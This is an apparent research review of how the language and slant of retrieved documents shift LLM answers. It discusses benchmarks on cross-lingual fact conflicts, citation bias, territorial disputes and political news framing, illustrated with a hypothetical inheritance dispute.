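| Model | Gap, question in source language | Gap, question in English | Conflict, question in source language | Conflict, question in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86.3% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.4% | 88.3% | 67.4% | 21.5% |
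| GPT-5.5 | 96.4% | 95.1% | 84.9% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.5, the most recent of the eight models, had the smallest difference between languages when only one article held the fact and the largest when the articles disagreed, so better reading skills evidently don't remove the effect. When the researchers put the true fact in the English article and the false one in the other, the gap reversed direction and was about as large, so the effect doesn't depend on the English article being the altered one. The gap nearly disappeared in the larger models when the articles agreed.

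The difference in task therefore explains most of the apparent contradiction between these results and those of Qi and colleagues. A model can use content to rule out a passage that lacks the answer, but when two passages answer the question equally well, little besides their language distinguishes them. The choice of model cannot explain the contradiction, because the same large models that nearly ignored language in the gap condition followed it in the conflict condition.

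It is unclear why the question's language has such a decisive effect. Using the three small models, Ki and colleagues checked the length and order of the articles, whether the topic was local to one culture, and two measures of how well the question and article matched inside the model, but none of these consistently explained the effect. Retraining can suppress it. In Llama, retraining cut the gap on conflicts from 63.0 points to 1.5, but the training examples included the correct answer. In the dispute over the house, the developer would first have to decide whether the English or the Arabic documents were right about what the brother owes his sister.

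### Does the foreign language matter?

In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether some foreign languages influence a model more than others. They translated two sets of English questions into ten languages, recorded six models' answers from their own knowledge, and then gave the models passages that supported or contradicted those answers. The answers to one set were names, such as those of people or places, and the other set had true-or-false questions that required some reasoning.

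Passages in Chinese, Japanese and Bengali were good at correcting a model's mistakes on the reasoning questions but much less so on questions about names. Passages in Swahili and Icelandic did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that the amount of training data in a language determines how persuasive its passages are on reasoning questions, while similarity to the language of the names determines this on factual questions. The same models were tested on both, so the reversal must be due to the task.

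The paper's explanation for it is less secure. Bengali doesn't fit well, because the paper treats it as rich in training data in one place and poor in another. A simpler explanation would be that a model has to convert a Japanese or Bengali spelling of a name into another script before it can answer, and can easily get it wrong. Answering "true" or "false" involves no such step, and neither does judging the sister's complaint, since the verdict requires no foreign name. On either explanation, a difference in script should be less of an obstacle in judging the complaint, although Arabic was not among the ten languages.

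Zhao and colleagues also tested a true passage against a false one in a different language. The paper describes the test conditions in two incompatible ways. On the reading that fits the numbers, GPT-4o-mini gave the correct name 66% of the time when the question was in the true passage's language and 29% when it was in the false one's, even when it had known the answer in both languages. The question's language had a large effect here too, in addition to any differences among foreign languages.

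### Which sources the model cites

A caseworker who wants to check an answer will probably open the documents it cites, so a language bias in the citations also affects which documents people read. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, measured this bias with 792 sentences from English reports, each supported by one known document. They gave six open models the question, the full set of documents and a sentence up to the opening bracket of its citation, then checked whether each model's most likely next output was the number of the right document. They repeated the test with only that document translated and the others left in English.

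All six models cited the right document less often after it was translated. When the document was in Arabic, the citation rate fell from 85.9% to 67.3% for Llama-3.3 70B and from 86.2% to 78.4% for Gemma-3 27B. Across models, the rate fell by an average of about 24 percentage points for Swahili and 8 for Spanish. The drops were usually largest when the document was in the middle of the set, where models already tend to overlook material.

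Some of this loss may be due more to the difficulty of matching than to a language preference. The sentences came from the English documents and share their wording, so the translated versions were harder to match. The translations were also done by machine, and their quality may have varied between languages.

When questions were in languages other than English, models more often favored documents in the question's language than documents in English. For each of 48 combinations of model and language, the researchers compared four arrangements, with the cited document and the remaining documents each in English or in the question's language. In 28 combinations, accuracy was highest when only the cited document was in the question's language, compared with about 12 expected if the arrangement made no difference.

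In a separate test, language sometimes outweighed relevance. Models had one document that answered an English question and one that did not. They cited the relevant document less often when it was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English than when both were in English. This seems to clash with the gap condition of *Where's Waldo?*, where large models found a fact in a foreign-language article with little trouble. But the two studies used different models and tasks. The citation study used only open models, and the small open models in *Where's Waldo?* also struggled with foreign-language articles. The citation study also had models find a source for a finished sentence, while *Where's Waldo?* had them answer a question, and no one has given the newest models both tasks.

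### From facts to judgments

Apart from the questions about the war in *Faux Polyglot*, all of these experiments test factual answers. The effect could be weaker for moral questions, because models already have something like an opinion on them. *Where's Waldo?* deliberately left out every question that a model could answer without the articles, so the articles' language could determine the answer. In the sister's case, however, a model can form a view from the facts in the question alone.

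Zhao and colleagues found that when a model knew the right answer and read a false passage in the same language, it kept its answer 13% of the time when the answer was a name and 28% of the time on true-or-false reasoning questions. These figures aren't comparable, because random guessing would get half of the true-or-false questions right and almost none of the names, so the gap doesn't show that passages have less influence where more reasoning is involved. Both figures are low enough to show that models usually follow a single contrary passage on factual questions, at least when they are instructed to answer from the passage.

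The questions about the invented war are the closest match to a moral dispute. Each side's documents justified that side. Some questions were requests for a balanced account, and others presupposed that one side was at fault. Answers to the balanced questions resembled the account in the question's language 45% of the time and the other account 34% of the time. For the loaded questions, the figures were 43% and 36%. Both differences are smaller than the one for directly contradictory facts about the festival, where the figures were 35% and 12%.

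An answer can also resemble one account without reaching the same conclusion. It could repeat most of the Arabic documents' arguments and still conclude that the son may keep the house. But the war questions show that the question's language can affect which side's reasons a person reads, and a caseworker who sees only one side's reasons may find it harder to disagree with the conclusion.

### Passages that change the language of the answer

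A model can also answer in the language of the passage instead of the language of the question, which researchers call language drift. Qi and colleagues found that their four models often gave the correct answer in the wrong language, even though the instruction named the required language and was written in it.

Two comparisons in the study help locate the cause. The first used a dataset with the same passages in 12 languages, so the researchers could change the language without changing the content. Accuracy was highest when the passage and question were in the same language, but it varied more with the question's language than with the passage's. The second used the same questions with and without lettered options. Without the options, the models did worse when the passage was in another language, but adding them almost eliminated the difference, because a letter is the same in every language.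 The models had understood the passage but had trouble writing the answer in the required language.

Newer and larger models drift into the wrong language less often, though drift is still not rare in some of them. When the articles conflicted in *Where's Waldo?*, models answered 95% of English questions in English and 92% of non-English questions in the right language. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98% and 96%. GPT-4.1 matched GPT-5.5 on English questions but answered about a fifth of non-English questions in the wrong language. These tests always included an English article, which probably helped keep answers to English questions in English.

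Drift could matter for judgments because the language a model reasons in can change how severely it judges, as the experiments with English and Chinese dilemmas showed. Together, the two findings suggest that Arabic passages could lead the model to reason in Arabic, which could change its verdict on the brother even if nothing in the passages bears on the dispute. This hypothesis is untested. No published study found so far has let retrieved passages change the language of a model's reasoning and then measured its moral verdicts.

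If retrieved documents shift a model's judgments by changing the language it reasons in, the size of the shift depends on how often that change happens. Li and colleagues found that changing the reasoning language shifted blame by about 7 points on average. If reasoning drifted into another language in 8% of cases, roughly the rate at which answers to non-English questions drifted in *Where's Waldo?*, the overall shift would be roughly half a point (0.08 × 7). Even for Ernie, the most affected model at about 24 points, it would be only about 2 points. Effects that small would be hard to tell from noise. But if Arabic documents led a model to reason in Arabic every time, the full shift could appear.

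The language of the visible answer doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth, because a model may reason in one language and reply in another. *Where's Waldo?* and the study by Zhao and colleagues both turned off the models' extended reasoning where possible, so neither shows how foreign-language passages affect that reasoning. The closest evidence comes from Nawal and colleagues, who found that their models mostly kept answering in English when only the page was in another language.

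### When the agent chooses the search language

In all the experiments in this section, the researchers either used the same question as the search query and the request to the model, or supplied the passages themselves. An agent writes its own search queries, which may be in a different language from the user's request. If a caseworker asks in English and the agent searches in Arabic, the retriever would favor Arabic documents. It is unknown whether the model would then rely on documents in the caseworker's language or in the language of its own latest search.

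Repeated searching could make the first choice of language hard to reverse. In *Faux Polyglot*, about two thirds of the results were in the language of the search. If an agent gets similar results and writes each new search in the language of most of what it has just read, it will keep searching in the language it started with. An agent that begins in English might read about the freedom to leave property by will, search for exceptions, and never find the Arabic rulings on fixed shares. In CocoonBench, agents did sometimes change languages, but they often didn't cover all the ones they needed.

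A developer could instruct the agent to search in both languages every time. The agent would then find the Arabic rulings, but they would conflict with the other documents it retrieves. A strong model uses documents in any language when they all take the same side. When they disagree, the results of *Where's Waldo?* suggest that it will tend to repeat the side written in the caseworker's language. Searching in both languages might therefore not change the agent's answer much.

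More specific questions may make a model rely less on passages in the question's language. In *Faux Polyglot*, broad requests for information about the festival produced answers that resembled the account in the question's language 57% of the time and the foreign account 25%. When the question asked for a detail that only one account contained, the figures were almost equal, at 41% and 40%. Asking such a question requires knowing that the detail exists, which an agent can learn from an earlier search. For example, an agent that read a passing mention of fixed shares could then ask what share a daughter receives, and the answer would depend on a document it might otherwise have ignored.

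## Territorial disputes: what happens when the documents change language

Ceuta is a city on the North African coast that Spain governs and Morocco claims. Spanish and Arabic documents might well favor different claims, so the question of whose territory it is comes closer to a contested judgment than most questions in the retrieval experiments. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked seven language models 720 such questions about 251 disputed territories, varying the language of the passages the models read before answering. Their benchmark, BordIRLines, is the closest direct test found so far of whether the language of a corpus changes an answer that people disagree about.

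### The questions and the passages

The questions come from BorderLines, an earlier dataset that Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) presented in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*. They built it from English Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes, keeping current disputes over land between at least two countries. For each territory, they wrote a multiple-choice question, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco, and translated it into each claimant's main language. Because translation software can be geopolitically biased, they translated the sentence template and the place names separately and then combined them. Of the 251 territories, 161 have a single controlling country and 90 do not.

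BordIRLines added passages from Wikipedia in 49 languages. It searched only the articles about each territory and its claimants, and gave the model the ten paragraphs whose embeddings were closest to the question's. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Command-R, which its developer trained specifically for RAG. BordIRLines prompted them to consider both the documents and their prior knowledge.

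The researchers compared six conditions, which they call retrieval modes. For Ceuta, they work like this:

| Retrieval mode | Spanish question | Arabic question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | No passages | No passages |
| Question's language | Spanish passages | Arabic passages |
| Question's language and English | Spanish and English | Arabic and English |
| English only | English | English |
| All relevant languages | Spanish, Arabic and English | Spanish, Arabic and English |
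| Swapped documents | Arabic | Spanish |

The swap is the mode that most resembles the mediation service, where a caseworker asks in English and the system searches Arabic documents.

### Scoring the answers

All the measures build on the concurrence score, which is 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't. In the 2023 paper's example, a model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic. Its factuality score is 100 because its English answer matches Wikipedia's. Its consistency score, the average concurrence over every pair of languages, is 33.3 because only one of the three pairs agrees. A model that gave the same answer in all three languages would have a consistency score of 100, whether that answer was "Spain" or "Morocco".

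A third measure, geopolitical bias, shows whether the answers follow the language of the question:

bias = (controller-language score − mean of the others) / mean of the others

The controller-language score is how often the model names the country in control when the question is in that country's language. "The others" are the same score for questions in the rival claimants' languages. For Ceuta, the controller-language score comes from the Spanish question and the other score from the Arabic one. The researchers average both scores over the territories before dividing, because the denominator would often be zero for a single territory.

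Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini named the controller 77.4% of the time in the controller's language and 63.8% in the others, which is a bias of +21.3%. With swapped documents, the scores were 68.9 and 72.1:

(68.9 − 72.1) / 72.1 = −4.4%

The full results list this as −4.5%, presumably because the researchers calculated it before rounding. A negative bias means people who asked in a rival's language were slightly more likely to be told that the controller owns the territory than people who asked in the controller's language.

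### What the swap did

This table gives the bias of each model in five of the six modes, in percent.

| Model | No retrieval | Question's language | English only | All relevant languages | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.3 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.3 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3 1B | 6.3 | 11.3 | 25.4 | 18.4 | −6.1 |
| Llama-3 3B | −5.8 | 12.6 | 6.2 | 1.9 | −8.3 |
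| Llama-3 8B | 25.4 | 24.5 | 4.6 | 13.0 | −9.0 |
| Command-R 7B | 3.5 | 45.8 | 29.8 | 40.9 | 16.7 |
| Command-R 35B | 31.2 | 12.9 | 15.8 | 6.1 | −0.8 |

With swapped documents, the bias was negative in five of the seven models, though only barely in Command-R 35B. GPT-4o was not one of the five. Li, Luo and colleagues attribute the −4.5 to GPT-4o in their appendix text, but their table lists it under GPT-4o-mini.

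Reading passages in the question's language lowered GPT-4o-mini's bias from +21.3 to +3.0. Replacing them with passages in the other claimant's language lowered it by another 7.5 points, to −4.5, so most of the total drop did not come from the change of language. The second comparison is fairer because the model has ten passages in both cases. On this measure, the bias fell in all seven models, by between 7.5 and 33.5 points, including the two where it stayed positive. These drops are better evidence of an effect than the number of models with a negative bias, especially since Llama-3 3B had a negative bias before it read any passages.

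A rough calculation shows why the sign changed in some models and not in others. Suppose that the gap between the two scores has two parts, a pull from the language of the question and a pull from the documents. When the passages are in the question's language, the two pulls work together, and after the swap they work against each other:

gap with passages in the question's language = question pull + document pull

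gap with swapped passages = question pull − document pull

For GPT-4o, the gaps were 8.9 and 3.5 percentage points, which gives a question pull of 6.2 and a document pull of 2.7. For Llama-3 8B, they were 14.8 and −6.3, so the question pull was about 4 and the document pull about 11. The document pull is positive in every model, at roughly 3 to 11 points, and the bias turns negative wherever the document pull exceeds the question pull. The two effects may not simply add, particularly when a territory has more than two claimants, but on this estimate the language of the question affected GPT-4o more than the documents it read.

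The shifts in GPT-4o were also small. After the swap, the share of answers naming the controller fell from 81.3% to 77.0% in the controller's language and rose from 72.3% to 73.6% in other languages. With 161 territories, those are net changes of about seven territories and two. The researchers ran the full experiment once, with random sampling turned off, so there are no error bars. They repeated a handful of questions with Llama and found that even differences of a few points were significant. This is evidence that the large changes in Llama-3 8B are real, but it doesn't establish that the changes in GPT-4o exceed noise.

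Retrieval also didn't reduce bias as dependably as the paper suggests. In the four models its main text covers, bias fell whether the passages were in the question's language or in all relevant languages. But in the three smallest models, passages in the question's language raised bias. Command-R 7B's bias rose from 3.5 to 45.8, so most of it came from using a corpus in the user's own language.

### Agreement without balance

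If one corpus is meant to serve speakers of several languages, it seems sensible to aim for the same answer in every language. GPT-4o was most consistent across languages with English passages only, scoring 90.1. It scored 85.2 with passages in all relevant languages, 82.7 with no passages and 76.9 with passages in the question's language. This is to be expected, since with English-only retrieval the answers in every language draw on much the same articles. Five of the seven models were more consistent with English passages than in any other retrieval mode.

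Yet GPT-4o's bias was 10.9% with English passages and only 2.4% with mixed ones. The two results are compatible because consistency depends on how often the answers differ between languages, while bias depends on whether those differences favor the side whose language the person used. GPT-4o's answers differed more often with mixed passages, but the differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, whereas the fewer differences with English passages mostly went in one direction. A developer who tracked only consistency would therefore choose the English corpus, even though it produced more bias.

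Llama-3 1B's consistency without retrieval was 93.5, the highest figure for any model in any mode. Its English answers matched Wikipedia 42.9% of the time, slightly less than the 43.5% expected from random guessing. The model may have been consistent simply because it preferred one position in the list of options.

Prompting can also make answers agree across languages. Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations*, gave GPT-4o some of the BorderLines questions in three languages each. Its answers matched across languages and named the country in control 66.6% of the time without retrieval and 81.6% with multilingual Wikipedia passages. This rose to 100% when the prompt also told it to compare the passages and weigh the opposing arguments. The results partly replicate the benefit of mixed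 passages, but the sample was probably tiny, because the reported percentages all fit a set of 20 territories. The prompt also told the model to work through the passages in English. Since the language a model reasons in can change its verdicts, using English may account for some of the improvement that the researchers attribute to weighing arguments.

The passages retrieved from a mixed corpus are also less mixed than the corpus itself. The two retrievers that Li, Luo and colleagues tested favored the language of the question, as retrievers in other studies did. A passage in that language was 1.29 times as likely to be retrieved as one in another language with OpenAI's embeddings, and 1.64 times as likely with M3, an open alternative. For questions in Armenian and Lao, all the retrieved passages were in the language of the question, while for Nepali and Haitian Creole, most were in other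 languages. For English questions, 93.9% of the passages in the "all relevant languages" mode were in English. An English-speaking caseworker who searched a mixed corpus like this one would see hardly any of the Arabic documents.

The models also didn't cite passages in each language in proportion to how many were retrieved. When GPT-4o answered Korean questions, 54.7% of the passages were in Korean, but they received only 28.5% of the citations. When it answered Traditional Chinese questions, 34.1% of the passages were in Traditional Chinese, and they received 44.9% of the citations. On average, the models showed no preference for passages in the question's language when that language was widely used. They showed some preference when it was less common, but the size of the preference varied greatly between languages.

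### Crimea, the Spratly Islands and the Yalu River

Averages over 251 territories don't show what the passages contained, so the researchers also looked at individual disputes. When asked about Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014, GPT-4o answered "Ukraine" in English, Russian and Ukrainian, with or without retrieved passages. GPT-4o-mini answered "Russia" in all three languages without retrieval and "Ukraine" in all three with it, whether the passages were in English, in the question's language or in a mixture of languages. Its answers were therefore perfectly consistent across languages both with and without retrieval, even though the answer itself changed.

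On the Russian question, GPT-4o-mini switched from "Russia" to "Ukraine" after reading only passages from Russian Wikipedia. We would not expect this if Russian text by itself pulled a model toward Russia's position. The researchers note that the retrieved passages largely favored Ukraine, and the content of those passages is a more likely explanation than their language.

The question's language mattered more for the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim. Without passages, GPT-4o assigned the islands to China when asked in Simplified or Traditional Chinese, and to Vietnam when asked in English, Malay, Tagalog or Vietnamese. Passages in the question's language changed none of these answers. English passages changed both Chinese answers to Vietnam, so the answers agreed in all six languages, although most of the passages were neutral or off topic and there was no obvious reason to favor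 Vietnam over the other claimants. An all-English corpus could likewise lead both mediation offices to agree that the son may keep the house, only because neither had seen a ruling on fixed shares.

The smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, drew conflicting conclusions from the same passage when asked in different languages. It was given only English passages and had to explain its answers and cite its sources. Retrieval returned one passage for the questions in all six languages, a plain alphabetical list of how each claimant classifies the islands. China, for example, lists them as part of Sansha in Hainan, and Vietnam as part of Khánh Hòa Province. Asked in Vietnamese, the model cited the list as evidence that Vietnam's claims are "well-established and recognized in its legal framework". Asked in Simplified Chinese, it cited the same list as evidence that China administers the islands through Sansha,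 and chose China, while in Tagalog it chose the Philippines.

The other passages may have differed somewhat between the questions, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But all of those passages were in English, as were the model's explanations. A neutral document therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will interpret it neutrally. If two caseworkers gave the model the same list of inheritance rules, and one asked in English and the other in Arabic, each might get the rule that suits their language.

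Nearly any text seems to have been enough to change GPT-4o-mini's answer about which country the Yalu River belongs to. Without passages, it assigned the river to China in every language. With English passages, it switched to North Korea for the questions in English, Korean and Traditional Chinese, even though the English passages that dealt with the dispute were all neutral. GPT-4o answered "China" throughout.

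### Language or content?

The swap can't show that language caused the shift, because it also changes the content. Arabic Wikipedia's paragraphs on Ceuta aren't translations of the Spanish ones. Different volunteers wrote them and may have chosen different facts.

Li, Luo and colleagues tried to measure differences in content by labeling which claimant each passage supported. GPT-4o did most of the labeling, and its labels matched those of human annotators poorly, with an F1 score of 0.26 (1 is perfect). One of their training examples, which describes Ceuta as "a Moroccan city under Spanish sovereignty", shows how hard the task is. The instructions count this as support for Spain, although "a Moroccan city" could as easily support Morocco. Without reliable labels, nobody can check whether the models' answers followed the language of the passages or which claimant the passages supported.

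Under a strict definition of relevance, only 21.5% of the retrieved passages discussed who owned the territory. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only the relevant passages in the question's language, or only the irrelevant ones, its bias was 10.0% or less, compared with 15.7% when it received the full set for the same questions. They have no firm explanation for the drop. If the passages' stance on ownership were the only cause of the bias, removing the irrelevant ones should have increased it.

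*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up study, provides better evidence for the role of content. The researchers replaced Wikipedia with articles from state media, outlets that a government owns or heavily influences, and asked the same 720 questions of the 2024 releases from four of the model families. In one set-up, a question in a country's language came with articles from that country's outlets, either domestic coverage or English coverage for foreign readers. For example, a question in Russian about Crimea would come with Russian state media articles in Russian or in English.

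The English articles produced the larger bias. For Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R it was above 100%, meaning the models named the controller more than twice as often in the controller's language as in the others. A language match can't explain this, because the articles were in English whatever the language of the question. The articles and the question were instead linked by country. Even in English, Russian state media wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia "annexed" it.

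Document language may still matter. English coverage written for foreigners may be more one-sided than domestic news, or the models may absorb a slant more readily from English text. Li, Haider and colleagues suspect that both are true and leave separating the two effects to later work.

Pooling the state media of all claimants made every model's answers more consistent and less biased than using one country's outlets, with both kinds of article. It also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers describe as a loss of factuality. In the original experiment, however, the answer key and the passages both came from Wikipedia, so reading the passages would be expected to bring the answers closer to the key. Lower agreement with pooled state media shows that the answers moved away from Wikipedia's view of who is in control. That will be an error in some disputes, but in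 others it will reflect a claim that Wikipedia's list doesn't settle.

### How far a border dispute resembles a moral one

BordIRLines made models choose one of the listed countries, and its prompt ruled out "all" and "none" as answers. In ordinary use, a model would probably describe the dispute and might decline to take sides. Forcing a choice turns a slight preference into a definite answer. The Yalu River forms the border between China and North Korea, so neither country makes much sense as an answer, and GPT-4o-mini's switch from one to the other may be weak evidence of its views.

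The answer format also changed the result. With passages in the question's language, GPT-4o-mini named a different owner for the Spratly Islands in three of the six languages when it had to cite and explain instead of just choosing. Its answer changed from Vietnam to China in English and Malay, and from China to the Philippines in Tagalog. An agent normally explains itself, so its answers could differ from the short ones used for the bias scores. The models also gave those short answers without writing any reasoning first, so the scores don't measure whether foreign-language passages change the language of a model's written reasoning.

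"Is Ceuta a territory of Spain or Morocco?" can be a question about who governs the city or about who has the right to it. Arabic passages that dwell on Morocco's claim might lead a model to read it as a question about rights. Its answer would then change even though its beliefs about who governs the city and what makes a claim just had not. Similarly, the same values can lead to different verdicts in the case of the two inheritance laws.

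Li, Haider and Callison-Burch argue that answers about territory should not vary with language. People can accept that another culture has different customs, they say, but one country's claim to a territory excludes another's. Ownership of the mother's house works in much the same way, but whether the son has wronged his sister is a separate question.

*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence that models answer factual and disputable questions differently. The disputable ones included the dispute between South Korea and Japan over the islands called Dokdo or Takeshima. Answers to factual questions varied mostly with the language of the question. On disputable questions, the model's own lean mattered more, especially when its home country was a party to the dispute. If this extends to retrieval, results for one model would be a poor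 guide to another on questions that involve values.

### Newer models

No published study found so far has repeated the document swap with models released in 2025 or 2026. The state-media experiment is recent, but it used the same 2024 models as earlier experiments so that the results could be compared. Newer models have mostly been tested on disputes without any documents, which shows only the effect of the question's language.

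They haven't clearly improved in that respect. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 24 political issues. Several were territorial, and for most of those the researchers asked which side was justified, which is closer to a moral question than whose territory it is. They tried changing the language of the question, rewording it, and adding arguments for one side or both. Changing the language shifted the models' positions most, usually toward the side that speaks that language.

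The added arguments were only a clause long, for example that Greek control of the Aegean islands creates instability. Ten passages of history might well have a larger effect, so these results don't establish that language outweighs evidence. Rewording alone also changed answers considerably on some issues. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models gave conflicting answers to three English versions of the same question, so the answer to a single translated question there would be very weak evidence about the effect of language.

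*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) gave three models the same set of statements in many languages, without asking them to play a national role. Agreement with the statements varied by language in a broadly similar way in all three models. The pattern remained when the researchers removed individual pairs of statements, which makes it less likely that one badly translated item was responsible.

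The exceptions are on Taiwan. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on the island's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and reports that 15 were inconsistent. That count seems to include models that did badly in both languages, since Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in each. Only GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini had perfect scores in both. But GPT-4o-mini is also the model that gave one answer on Crimea in all three languages and the opposite answer in all three once it had passages to read, so a model can answer consistently across question languages and still be easily swayed by its corpus.

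## How the content of sources moves judgments when the language stays the same

Suppose now that both mediation offices search only English documents. One has guides by English lawyers and the other has Arabic rulings in English translation, so the documents differ only in content. No experiment has tested this case, but studies of political news and moral dilemmas give some idea of how much that difference could shift an agent's judgments.

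### How two accounts of one subject differ

Like the articles on Ceuta, most Wikipedia articles on the same subject are written separately in each language, although their writers often consult the English version. In *Uncovering Differences in Persuasive Language in Russian versus English Wikipedia*, Li, Panasyuk and Callison-Burch (2024) compared articles on 22,046 subjects covered in both languages. They chose subjects whose articles link to Russian state-sponsored news sites, so the sample doesn't represent Wikipedia as a whole.

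To measure how much of each article uses persuasive language, the researchers first gave GPT-4 a list of persuasion techniques with definitions. But it found persuasion in 88% of the paragraphs in a test set of news articles, where trained people had found it in 41%. The researchers then had a language model write 324 true-or-false questions about persuasion and kept the 12 whose answers best matched the human labels. One question was whether the author uses loaded or emotionally charged words. GPT-4 answered the 12 questions for every paragraph of the Wikipedia articles and picked out the persuasive phrases. An article's score is the share of its words in those phrases.

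For example, the title of the Russian edition's article on the 2021 protests in Russia mentions that the protesters supported Alexei Navalny, and the English edition's title doesn't. The Russian text uses a word that translates as "oppositionist" where the English text uses "opposition leader", and GPT-4 marked only the first as loaded. The Russian article scored 0.612 and the English one 0.521. After translation into English, the Russian article still scored 0.587, so most of the gap comes from what the authors wrote, not the language GPT-4 read it in.

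The same was true of the whole collection. The researchers ranked the articles by score and measured how far the rankings overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. The ranking of the Russian articles had an overlap of 0.85 with the ranking of their English translations, but only 0.29 with the ranking of the original English articles. Neither edition was much more persuasive overall (average scores were 0.116 for Russian and 0.137 for English), but which one scored higher depended on the subject. The article on the Russian occupation of Kherson scored higher in Russian, and the one on the 2015–2016 violence between Israelis and Palestinians scored almost twice as high in English.

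The scores are crude. In an article about a museum fire in Brazil, GPT-4 marked words such as "fire" and "ruins" as persuasive, so a high score may only mean that the subject is grim. This matters less when both articles cover the same subject. The scores also show little about which facts each edition leaves out, and omissions may affect a reader's judgment more than loaded words do.

### Which slanted facts reach the answer

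A source can have a slant even if every sentence in it is true, because its author decides which facts to include. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, tested whether this kind of slant passes into a model's answers. Their benchmark, PoliFrameQA, has 1,907 questions about US political news. Each comes with three short articles in English, one each from a left-leaning, a center and a right-leaning source, as classified by the media-rating company AllSides. The researchers kept only questions that a model could answer from any one of the three articles.

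One question was how Dan Bishop's association with President Trump helped him win a special election in North Carolina. The NBC News article began with a scandal over illegal ballot harvesting, while the Fox News article began with a Trump rally. A model given all three articles credited the rally with "energizing Republican support" and mentioned the scandal only in general terms.

To score such answers, the researchers listed the facts that each article could contribute. GPT-4o-mini answered every question from each article separately, and another model split the answers into about 71,400 single facts. About 47,000 appeared in more than one side's account. A fact that only one side reported counted as slanted if, compared with the other two accounts, including it could sway readers. About 5,200 facts met this definition. The judgment is subjective, and five people who labeled a sample agreed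 only moderately. The automatic labels for the full set matched the human labels about as well as the people's labels matched one another.

The benchmark has three measures:

coverage = neutral facts in the answer / all neutral facts on the list

bias ratio = slanted facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

selective bias of a side = that side's slanted facts in the answer / all of that side's slanted facts

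In an invented example, three articles cover a proposed inheritance law. The list has 20 neutral facts, two slanted facts from the left, two from the right and one from the center. A model's answer contains 12 facts, made up of ten neutral facts from the list and both slanted facts from the right. Its coverage is 10/20, or 0.5, and its bias ratio is 2/12, or 0.17. Selective bias is 1 for the right and 0 for the other two sides. Adding 12 facts that aren't on the list would halve the bias ratio to 0.08 without removing either slanted fact, so a low ratio can result from padding as well as from less slant.

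The next table shows the results for seven models on a sample of 500 questions. The margins of error are about 0.02 for coverage, 0.01 for the bias ratio and 0.05 to 0.06 for selective bias.

| Model | Words per answer | Coverage | Bias ratio | Selective bias, left | Selective bias, center | Selective bias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 125 | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
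| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 0.359 | 0.118 | 0.411 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 0.379 | 0.120 | 0.463 | 0.505 | 0.539 |
| Qwen2 7B | 94 | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.598 | 0.610 | 0.596 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 0.387 | 0.115 | 0.463 | 0.530 | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97 | 0.373 | 0.090 | 0.543 | 0.656 | 0.617 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85 | 0.378 | 0.100 | 0.551 | 0.640 | 0.582 |

All seven models repeated between 41% and 66% of the slanted facts, depending on the model and the side. In the two model families with a large and a small version of the same release, the large version repeated 3 to 13 percentage points more of the slanted facts from each side, while its coverage was about the same. Some of these six differences are within the margin of error, but all go in the same direction.

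Newer models didn't clearly improve either. Llama 3.1 8B repeated fewer slanted facts than Llama 2 7B, but its answers were half as long and left out more neutral facts, so slanted facts made up a larger share of what it wrote. The bias ratio was the same for Qwen2 7B and Qwen3 8B, and selective bias differed little. The benchmark hasn't covered the strongest models of 2026.

These results support the claim that slant in the sources reaches the models' answers, but not the claim that one side's slant does so more easily. On the full set of questions, all four models that the researchers ranked repeated more of the right's slanted facts than of the center's, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval for every gap includes zero. When the researchers regenerated some answers with different random seeds, selective bias varied by up to 7 points, more than any of the gaps. Several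 newer models repeated the center's slanted facts most often.

### Why asking for neutrality helped so little

Lai and colleagues tried two prompts and two kinds of training to reduce slant in the answers of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B. One prompt was a short instruction to be neutral, and the other explained what left, center and right reporting are and asked for balance. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the better one, which here was the one with fewer slanted facts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from the same pairs to score answers, and the first is trained to score well. The researchers applied RLHF only to Llama.

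Every method lowered coverage. The short instruction lowered Llama's coverage from 0.447 to 0.437 and its bias ratio from 0.079 to 0.067. DPO lowered them much further, to 0.228 and 0.026. The researchers conclude that the methods mostly made the models include less information. A plausible reason is that the training preferred answers with fewer slanted facts and did not reward keeping neutral ones, so a model could easily do well by leaving out both kinds.

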